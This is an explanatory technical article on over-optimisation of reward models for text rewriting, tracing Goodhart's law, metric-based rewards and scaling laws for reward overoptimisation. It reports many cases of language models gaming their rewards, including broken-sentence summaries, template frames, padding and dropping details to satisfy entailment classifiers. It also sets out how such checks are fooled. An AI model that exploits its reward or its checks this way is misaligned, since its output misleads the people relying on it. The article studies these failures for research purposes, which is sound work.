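# Over-optimisation of reward models trained on threshold rules for text quality

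## Reward models, threshold rules and Goodhart's law

A reward model is a neural network that gives a text a single score meant to represent its quality. Developers use reward models to score a language model's outputs, then train the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. Most reward models learn from human judgements about which of two texts is better. Some systems for rewriting text, for instance to make a paragraph shorter or more formal, instead use a threshold rule, a hand-written test that passes or fails an output by comparing measured quantities with fixed cut-offs. An output passes if enough words changed, a classifier classifies the meaning as intact and the length is right. The reward model learns from the results, called threshold labels, which are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

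A threshold rule is attractive because a program can apply it to any number of outputs without anyone reading them. The danger is over-optimisation, which means training a model past the point where a higher score on the proxy (the measure that stands in for quality) still goes with better output. The model can then raise its score without improving the writing. This is usually called gaming, a term that does not imply intent on the model's part.

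### The training pipeline

Threshold-rule systems adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) sets out the standard sequence for this method in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The sequence starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned only to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train this model on examples of the task done well. For rewriting, each example pairs an instruction and a source text with a good rewrite. The resulting SFT model can already do the task passably.

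The reward model comes next. Developers sample two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a judge marks one as better than another. The network itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of comparisons from 1952. Each item i has a hidden score r(i), and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the scores to the judge's choices means minimising this loss for each pair:

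loss = −log σ(r(good) − r(bad))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the good text leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if the bad text leads by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and it falls as the good text's lead grows. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score has no absolute meaning. The formula also does not include the reason the good text was better. If the better texts in the training pairs are also longer, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer texts higher scores.

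*RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the main published case of training on threshold labels, uses exactly this loss, but with a rule as the judge. The good text is an output that passes the rule, and the bad text is an output for the same source that fails it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a noisy judge, whose inconsistency gives information about how close two texts are. Under a rule, an output that barely passes always beats one that barely fails, so the loss keeps falling however far apart their scores move, and the labels don't indicate how large the gap should be. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) met this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* when they used a large reward model as an automatic judge. Their labels were miscalibrated, and they rescaled the scores of the trained reward models afterwards.

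Instead of using the pairwise loss, which sets no upper limit on the score, a developer could train the network as an ordinary classifier, since threshold labels are already zeros and ones. The score would then be a probability, so it could not exceed 1. Lambert describes this kind of training for models that predict whether an answer to a problem is correct.

In the last step the language model becomes the policy, meaning the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. It writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the ones with high scores. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is most often the SFT model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the common form:

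penalised reward = R(s, a) − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

Here s is the prompt, a is the output and R is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over texts the policy writes, of the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the SFT model's probability. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy often writes text that the SFT model would almost never write. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

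How much protection the penalty gives depends on β. Lambert derives the policy that maximises the penalised reward, which multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by exp(R/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. If β is 0.1, an output that scores one point more than another gains a relative factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the two end up equally common even if the reference model writes the higher-scoring one 22,000 times less often. If β is 1, the factor is only 2.7. The penalty for a given departure from the reference model is the same whether the departure makes the text better or worse.

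### What a threshold rule measures

The edit ratio is the word-level edit distance between source and output, divided by the number of words in the source. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the source into the output. The length ratio is the output's length divided by the source's.

In an invented example, the source has ten words, "The engineers finished the bridge two months before the deadline", and the rewrite has eight, "The engineers completed the bridge two months early". Changing "finished" to "completed" and "before" to "early" takes two substitutions, and removing "the deadline" takes two deletions, so the edit distance is 4. The edit ratio is 4/10 = 0.4 and the length ratio is 8/10 = 0.8. For comparison, the human-written rewrites in Shu and colleagues' benchmark have an average edit ratio of 0.71 overall,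 0.37 for requests to shorten and 1.34 for requests to elaborate.

The meaning check uses entailment scores from a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The forward score is the probability that the output follows from the source, and the reverse score is the probability that the source follows from the output. The table gives both ratios for several outputs from the same source, and the entailment scores that a sound classifier should return.

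| Output | Edit ratio | Length ratio | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, unchanged | 0 | 1.0 | high | high |
| The engineers completed the bridge two months early. | 0.4 | 0.8 | high | high |
| The engineers completed the bridge two months early and under budget. | 0.5 | 1.1 | low | high |
| The engineers completed the bridge. | 0.6 | 0.5 | high | low |
| With regard to the bridge, it was the engineers who brought it to completion at a point in time two months in advance of the deadline. | 2.0 | 2.6 | high | high |

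A minimum edit ratio catches copying, which would otherwise get high entailment scores because every text entails itself. A low forward score indicates made-up content, such as "under budget", which nothing in the source supports. A low reverse score indicates an omission, such as the loss of the two months. The length ratio catches summaries that are too long and expansions that are too short. Shu and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these measures, because a barely edited text can have high entailment scores and a heavily edited one can contain made-up content.

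The padded sentence at the bottom of the table would pass every cut-off in RewriteLM's rule, even for a request to elaborate, while the plain eight-word rewrite would fail for changing too little. Most editors would rank the plain rewrite higher. Shu and colleagues had language experts rate outputs from 0 to 2 on instruction success, content preservation, factuality, coherence and fluency. Their threshold rule covers content preservation and factuality through the entailment scores, but has no term for fluency or tone. The instruction affects the test only when a keyword marks it as a request to shorten or expand, so "make it more polite" and "make it less polite" lead to the same test.

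The edit distance between two texts cannot exceed the word count of the longer one or be smaller than the difference between their word counts. An edit ratio of 1.2, the minimum in RewriteLM's rule, is therefore possible only if the output is at least a fifth longer than its source. The outputs of Shu and colleagues' final model have an average length ratio of 1.91, so their average edit ratio should be at least 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.29. At least one of these two averages must have been computed differently, so it would be unsafe to compare the reported edit ratios with the rule's minimum.

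Researchers also evaluate rewriting with SARI, GLEU and ROUGE, which compare an output with a reference, normally a person's rewrite of the same source. All three count matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

- SARI considers source, output and reference together. It scores how well the output's added, kept and deleted n-grams agree with those of the reference, and averages the three results.
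- GLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It penalises only the n-grams that the rewrite was supposed to change.
- ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers. Shu and colleagues use Updated-ROUGE, a version that looks only at the sentences that changed.

A good rewrite that happens to use other words than the reference scores poorly on all of them.

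### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in the 1990s, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025). The law applies to reward models because they are measures. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models perform the same task, taking in a text and returning a score for its quality. Gehrmann also says that developers commonly use metrics to produce training data for reward models, but pay little attention to which metrics they use. A threshold rule is an example of this use, since it combines a few metrics through cut-offs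 to produce labels.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that the adage covers. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, bear most directly on reward models.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with quality. In the simplest model, the proxy equals quality plus random noise, so the outputs with the highest proxy scores include some that are good and some that scored high by chance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. More selection still yields better output in this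 model.

Extremal Goodhart is worse because the highest proxy scores belong to unusual outputs, for which the old relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. In Gao and colleagues' example from question answering, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. In their experiments, true quality first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

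Extra optimisation of a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these outcomes weak Goodhart and strong Goodhart, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. A long tail, meaning a few outputs whose quality the measure overstates enormously, favours strong Goodhart. Language models can write so many different texts that such outputs seem likely to exist for most rules, but how common they are for a given rule has to be measured.

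An exact rule reward uses the threshold rule's score directly. That score stops at 1, so once an output passes, the policy gains nothing by pushing the edit ratio from 1.3 to 3. A reward model trained on the rule's labels can create that incentive. The winning text in its training pairs tends to have more changed words, and the pairwise loss sets no ceiling on the score, so the score may keep rising with the edit ratio far beyond the cut-off.

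### Two gaps between good writing and the reward

Two gaps therefore separate good writing from the score that trains the policy. The quality-to-rule gap consists of poor outputs that pass the rule and good outputs that fail it, like the padded sentence and the plain one in the table. The rule-to-model gap consists of outputs that the reward model scores highly although they fail the rule, or scores low although they pass. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction for human feedback. Their experiments cover the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. As an example of the second mismatch, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so.

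More threshold labels or a larger reward model can narrow the gap between the rule and the reward model, and using the rule itself as the reward removes that gap. None of these remedies affects the gap between text quality and the rule, because they all still rely on the same rule.

A threshold rule makes diagnosis easier than human labelling does in one respect, because the rule is a program that developers can run on the policy's outputs at any point in training. If the reward model's score rises while the share of outputs that pass the rule stalls or drops, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. If the pass rate also rises but readers find the writing no better, the rule itself is at fault, and developers can learn this only from readers.

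## 2017 to mid-2023: text metrics as rewards, and the shortcuts models found

Before training reward models on threshold labels, researchers used automatic text scores directly as rewards. A supervised model learns to predict each next word of a reference text, but researchers judge it by the ROUGE or SARI score of its whole output. These scores are calculated by counting matches, so they provide no gradient for ordinary training. Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each finished output, so it can raise the score directly. Researchers tried this on summarisation, simplification and sentence compression, and several of them found that their models could score well with bad writing. The policy was trained on the score itself, without a reward model trained on labels, so these failures come from the quality-to-rule gap.

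### ROUGE as a reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They began with supervised training and then switched to a reward, ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. For each article the model wrote one summary by sampling from its predicted word probabilities and another by always taking the likeliest word. With r as the ROUGE-L score, the loss was:

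loss = (r(likeliest) − r(sampled)) · log p(sampled)

Here p(sampled) is the probability the model gives to the sampled summary. Minimising the loss makes that summary more probable if it outscored the other one, and less probable if it scored lower. A third model was trained on a mixture of this loss and the ordinary supervised loss. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

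| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE scores in the table and by far the least readable summaries. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a motor-racing story included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same story. A fragment can match words in the reference, and ROUGE does not measure grammar. The drop in relevance is more surprising, because ROUGE is meant to measure whether a summary has the right content.

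When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, which counts matching pairs of words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. They addressed this with the mixed loss, whose supervised part makes word sequences from human summaries more probable and so discourages fragments. The model trained on the mixed loss scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the one trained on the reward alone, but readers preferred it to both other models. Later systems use a KL penalty for a similar purpose, which doesn't require a reference for every source.

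### Copying the source

Simplification has the opposite problem, because a model can do well by changing very little. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted how many words of the target sentences already occur in the source. The figure was 73% for Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children, and 83% for data from Wikipedia. A supervised model trained on such pairs often repeated the source with a few trivial changes. They turned to reinforcement learning to make it change more, with a weighted sum as the reward:

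reward = simplicity + 0.25 · relevance + 0.5 · fluency

The simplicity term uses SARI. The relevance term is the similarity between numerical representations of the source and the output, and the fluency term is a language model's average probability per word. An unchanged copy gets a perfect relevance score and usually a decent fluency score, so only the SARI term discourages copying.

On 100 Newsela sentences, the reward raised people's simplicity ratings from 2.56 to 3.10 out of 5, while ratings for fluency and for preserving the meaning barely changed. The edits were less varied than intended, because the model had learned to simplify mostly by cutting. Deletions rose from 6.0 to 8.5 per sentence, while substitutions fell from 1.7 to 1.4 and insertions from 0.13 to 0.07. The human editors made 3.4 substitutions per sentence. Readers found the results simpler, so this is not gaming, but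 it is an early sign that rewarding change does not necessarily produce rewording.

*Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) also tried to reduce copying. It added a reward for abstraction, meaning wording not taken directly from the article, and reported much more abstractive summaries with ROUGE scores close to or above the best at the time.

### The Summary Loop and its guardrails

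ROUGE and SARI both need a reference. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) describes a summariser, built at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020, that needs none. The training procedure blanks out up to 15 keywords in an article, and a second model tries to fill them in using the summary. The coverage score is the share of blanks this model fills correctly with the summary minus the share it fills correctly without it. A language model scores fluency, and the reward is the fluency score plus five times the coverage score, under a fixed word limit. The researchers froze both scoring models during training because they feared that models learning together could coordinate and cheat.

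The summariser found shortcuts anyway. It repeated itself, and it ran into the word limit in the middle of sentences. In one case it learned to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filled in with names and keywords from the article. This earned a small but reliable coverage score, but the statements were often false.

The researchers responded with guardrails, which are added rules that cut the reward when a known shortcut appears. Each one subtracts 2 points:

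- The repetition guardrail applies if any run of three words occurs twice.
- The unfinished-sentence guardrail applies if the model never produces its end-of-text marker.
- The frame guardrail compares the last 100 summaries, and applies if one word occupies the same position in more than half of them. In the example, "talks" was the second word too often.

After training, 2% of summaries showed repetition, 5% had no proper ending and 2.5% followed a frame. These low rates cover only the patterns the guardrails check for. When the first author checked 200 summaries without knowing which system wrote them, 24% of the Summary Loop's contradicted the article and 18% had an ungrammatical sentence, compared with 11% and 7% for an older supervised system. Yet the Summary Loop's output scored higher than human-written summaries on both parts of its reward, coverage (0.404 against 0.392) and fluency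 (0.627 against 0.612). Laban and colleagues attribute this to direct optimisation of the two scores.

Subtracting a penalty also does not remove all of the reward. By the averages above, a typical finished summary scores about 5 × 0.404 + 0.627 = 2.65, so one that triggers a guardrail still scores about 0.65.

### Keep it Simple: multiplying the scores

The next system from the group closed that loophole. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained a model to simplify whole paragraphs without reference texts. The reward is a product:

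reward = simplicity × fluency × salience × guardrails

Every factor lies between 0 and 1, and each guardrail is either 1 or 0. They chose a product because it falls sharply when any one factor does. A plain copy of the source, for example, would score 1 for fluency and salience but 0 for simplicity. The average of these scores is 0.67, but their product is 0. If the scores were added instead, a model could make up for a low score on one quality with high scores on the others, and training it to maximise reward would encourage this.

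Simplicity is itself the product of two scores. One uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula that estimates the school grade a text suits from the length of its sentences and words. The aim is a drop that depends on the starting level, for example 3.1 grades for a text at grade 10. The other score concerns word frequency, on a scale from 0 for unknown words to 8 for the commonest. It compares the average frequency of the inserted words with that of the deleted ones, and the target is a rise of 0.4, the median in professionally simplified text:

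lexical score = 1 − |rise − 0.4| / 0.4, with a minimum of 0

The score therefore peaks at the target and returns to zero at a rise of 0.8, so the model gains nothing by using ever more common words. The formula can also misjudge a good edit. "Vigorous" has a frequency of 3.54 and "strong" 5.23, so a rewrite that only replaces "vigorous" with "strong" has a rise of 1.69, which makes both its lexical score and its whole reward 0. In a full paragraph, other edits would usually lower the average.

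Fluency also has two parts. The first compares the probability a fixed language model gives the output with the probability it gives the source. The second is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real paragraphs from generated ones. The researchers added it because they expected the policy to find flaws in any fixed model, for instance by altering capital letters. They retrained the discriminator after every 2,000 samples so that it could adapt to new tricks. The salience score uses the Summary Loop's fill-in test but blanks out all content words, about 40% of the text, because a simplified paragraph should keep nearly everything.

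Each of the two guardrails sets the reward to zero when an output violates it. The brevity guardrail requires a length ratio between 0.6 and 1.5, a range that includes 98% of the professional simplifications. This prevents the model from deleting most of the text or padding it. The inaccuracy guardrail rejects any output that names a person, place or organisation missing from the source. This blocks invented names but also blocks some good rewrites, such as one that replaces "La Paz" with "Bolivia". It does not catch errors that introduce no new name. In one published example, the source states that a library held 54 of its 70 summer camps "virtually", but the model wrote "54 were held mostly", omitting that the camps were virtual. Guardrails also appear in later work, as a repetition penalty in an on-device rewriter and as copy and length penalties in 2026.

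The training algorithm generates eight candidates for each paragraph and compares each one's reward with the average of the eight. If all eight trigger a guardrail, their rewards are all set to zero, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that paragraph.

Laban and colleagues trained versions of the model that each left out one factor, to see what that factor contributed. The version without salience dropped facts, and the one without simplicity sometimes made the text harder to read. The version without fluency produced "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone", because extra full stops shorten sentences and so lower the grade level. Despite its broken text, this version outscored the full model on almost every automatic metric. Its SARI score was 0.718, against 0.709 for the full model, and 95% of its paragraphs improved on Lexile, a separate readability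 measure, against 72%.

Even the full model did best on the measure it had trained on. It lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of every test paragraph, while the professional editors did so for 87%. It lowered the Lexile score, which was not used in training, for 72% of paragraphs, compared with the editors' 79%. Comparing the trained measure with a related one outside the reward is an easy way to check for over-optimisation, although the version without fluency shows that the second measure can fail in the same way.

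In a study with 244 valid submissions, people answered comprehension questions in 143 seconds on average with the model's text and 174 seconds with the original, an 18% saving that came partly from the text being shorter. After an adjustment for length, people worked 1.06 times as fast with the model's text as with the original, and 1.15 times as fast with the editors' versions.

Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim (2022), in *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning*, averaged scores for fluency, similarity and length, rather than multiplying them, to train a model that shortens sentences by deleting words. With only a few candidates at each step, the model tended to keep just the first words of the sentence. The researchers also ran a search program that swapped words in and out to maximise the same fluency and similarity scores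 under a fixed length. The search reached higher rewards than the trained model, but on four of five test sets the trained model's output was about as close to the reference compressions, or closer. This fits over-optimisation, but the researchers also suggest that the fixed length may have limited the search.

### Entailment as a reward

None of these rewards checks directly whether the output is true to its source. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) was an early attempt to reward entailment, and the reward worked better in combination with ROUGE than alone. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, dropped ROUGE and reference texts altogether. Their reward is the log of the probability, according to an 11-billion-parameter classifier, that the summary follows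 from the article. This is the forward entailment score of a threshold rule, without a cut-off:

reward = (1 − α) · log P(summary follows from article) − α · (KL penalty)

The policy started from a supervised model trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. These summaries are poor examples of accuracy because each is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts missing from the rest. Raters found only 24% of them fully supported by the article.

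The table compares the supervised model with two trained policies, with stronger (α = 0.2) and weaker (α = 0.1) KL penalties. The policy with the weaker penalty also sampled more freely during training, so the penalty is not the only difference between them. The classifier's figures cover the whole test set, while the raters' figures cover 100 articles, each judged by three raters. Length is in tokens (words and punctuation marks).

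| Model | Entailed (classifier) | Supported (raters) | Relevant (raters) | Length | Tokens found in article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 | 69% |
| Stronger penalty | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 | 72% |
| Weaker penalty | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 | 75% |

This is the strongest case in the period for an automatic reward. The share of supported summaries doubled, and the raters also found the summaries more relevant and concise. The gap between classifier and raters was 37 points before training and 38 after training with the weaker penalty, so nearly all of the apparent gain was real. The absolute level is less encouraging, because after this training the classifier accepted 95% of the summaries and the raters only 57%.

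The share of summary words taken from the article rose, but the copied passages stayed very short, so the policy was not lifting whole phrases. The clearer change was that summaries became shorter as the KL penalty weakened, because the policy learned to leave out details that might be wrong. A forward score cannot penalise this loss of detail. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspicion of manslaughter on which the police had arrested two people. In another 13 it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, for example "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida".

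With the same settings, policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed their summary length only slightly, but one with 220 million shortened its summaries to half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues call this shortening reward hacking. They suggest that a larger reference model may more reliably assign low probability to uninformative summaries, which would make the KL penalty more effective.

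The classifier could not detect most of the remaining errors. Of 39 summaries that the raters found unsupported, 28 contained a small invention such as a name, number or job title. The classifier had accepted most of these, and further optimisation against this reward would not remove the errors it accepted. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. He had been an ambassador, so the classifier may have relied on information from its own training.

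### Why entailment classifiers are easy to satisfy

An entailment classifier trained on labelled pairs of sentences can often get the label right by assuming that a text entails any sentence made of its own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, called this the lexical overlap heuristic. In MNLI, a standard training set, they found 2,158 examples that support the heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a "not" in the first sentence that is missing from the second, so a classifier can label those correctly with another crude rule.

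Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, and the heuristic gives the wrong answer for half of them. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four classifiers with good scores on MNLI nearly always answered "entailed". On the pairs where that answer was wrong, most of their scores were under 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT, the best language model of the four, got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong.

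This weakness especially affects rewriting, because a light rewrite keeps much of the source's wording. Checking entailment in both directions does not catch a swap. The two sentences about the lawyer contain the same words, so a classifier that relies on word overlap will accept that each entails the other.

Classifiers of this type still show the weakness. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard training scored 85% on MNLI but 10% on the non-entailed HANS pairs that target lexical overlap. The best corrective method raised the HANS score to 54%, about the level of guessing, and results varied widely between training runs. BERT dates from 2018, so this is evidence about the usual training recipe more than about the best current models. Larger models can also rely on surface cues. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted language models tended to do worse on inference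 pairs with less word overlap, although this is only a correlation. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues induced a similar reliance on cues in another task. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on medical cases, some of which included a suggested diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. On new cases, its accuracy was 66% without a suggestion and 37% when the suggestion was wrong.

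Adding filler is an even easier way to raise a classifier's score than reusing words. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, appended fixed, content-free sentences to summaries and scored them with six metrics. The additions raised scores from the entailment-based metric and from models built for the task, often by more than the difference between a less and a more factual summariser. Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary could raise its score as much as correcting the fault did. Under a threshold rule, such filler would also help a text pass the edit and length tests, as the padding does in the sentence about the bridge.

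GPT-4o-mini, a general language model that Ramprasad and Wallace prompted to judge consistency, was the most resistant of the six. Filler hardly changed its scores. It is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so stronger judges may do better. It did have the weakness that the O'Malley case suggests. When the researchers altered source documents to contradict well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents. A rewriter that "corrects" its source could therefore pass a check meant to ensure that the meaning is unchanged.

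## 2022 to 2024: measuring how far a reward model can be optimised

Researchers found the shortcuts in early metric-based rewards by reading outputs after training. Finding the point in training where quality starts to fall is much more expensive, because people would have to rate large numbers of outputs at many stages. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

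### The gold reward model

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers defined true quality as this model's score. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against each proxy and tracked both its score and the gold score.

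They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the change in gold score:

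best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast true quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n, where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d.

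Here is the best-of-n curve for the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at about 150 samples, and a third of the gain is lost by 60,000. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in line with d, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop.

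Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much noisier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

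### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while *b* fell smoothly, so most of the benefit came from weaker over-optimisation. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

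More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square-root form. In their theory,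 the achievable gain is proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, so K should grow with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In the simplest case, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

In the least expected of the 2022 results, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the run early, because training settled at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning requires a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

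*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with other models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Theory can say more about when a KL penalty helps. It starts from the formula that Lambert gives for the best policy, which takes only a few steps to derive. For one prompt, write π(y) for the new policy's probability of output y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is:

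Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The products π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) are not yet probabilities, because they do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise is then β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

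Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Training only approximates it, but Aouad and colleagues applied the formula directly by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. They found the same dependence on data as with best-of-n. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, points out that the tilt can amplify a reward's errors when the reward is misaligned with true quality. This is because the exponential applies to the whole reward, including its errors.

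### When the penalty fails

The tail of the error, which separates weak from strong Goodhart, also affects whether a KL penalty limits over-optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true quality stays the same.

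A policy can get a high average reward while producing extreme outputs very rarely. Suppose it raises the probability of outputs with a reward above t to 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. These outputs contribute at least 10 points to its average reward, whatever t is. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model depends on how rare those outputs were under that model. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model's probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^−t.

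| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

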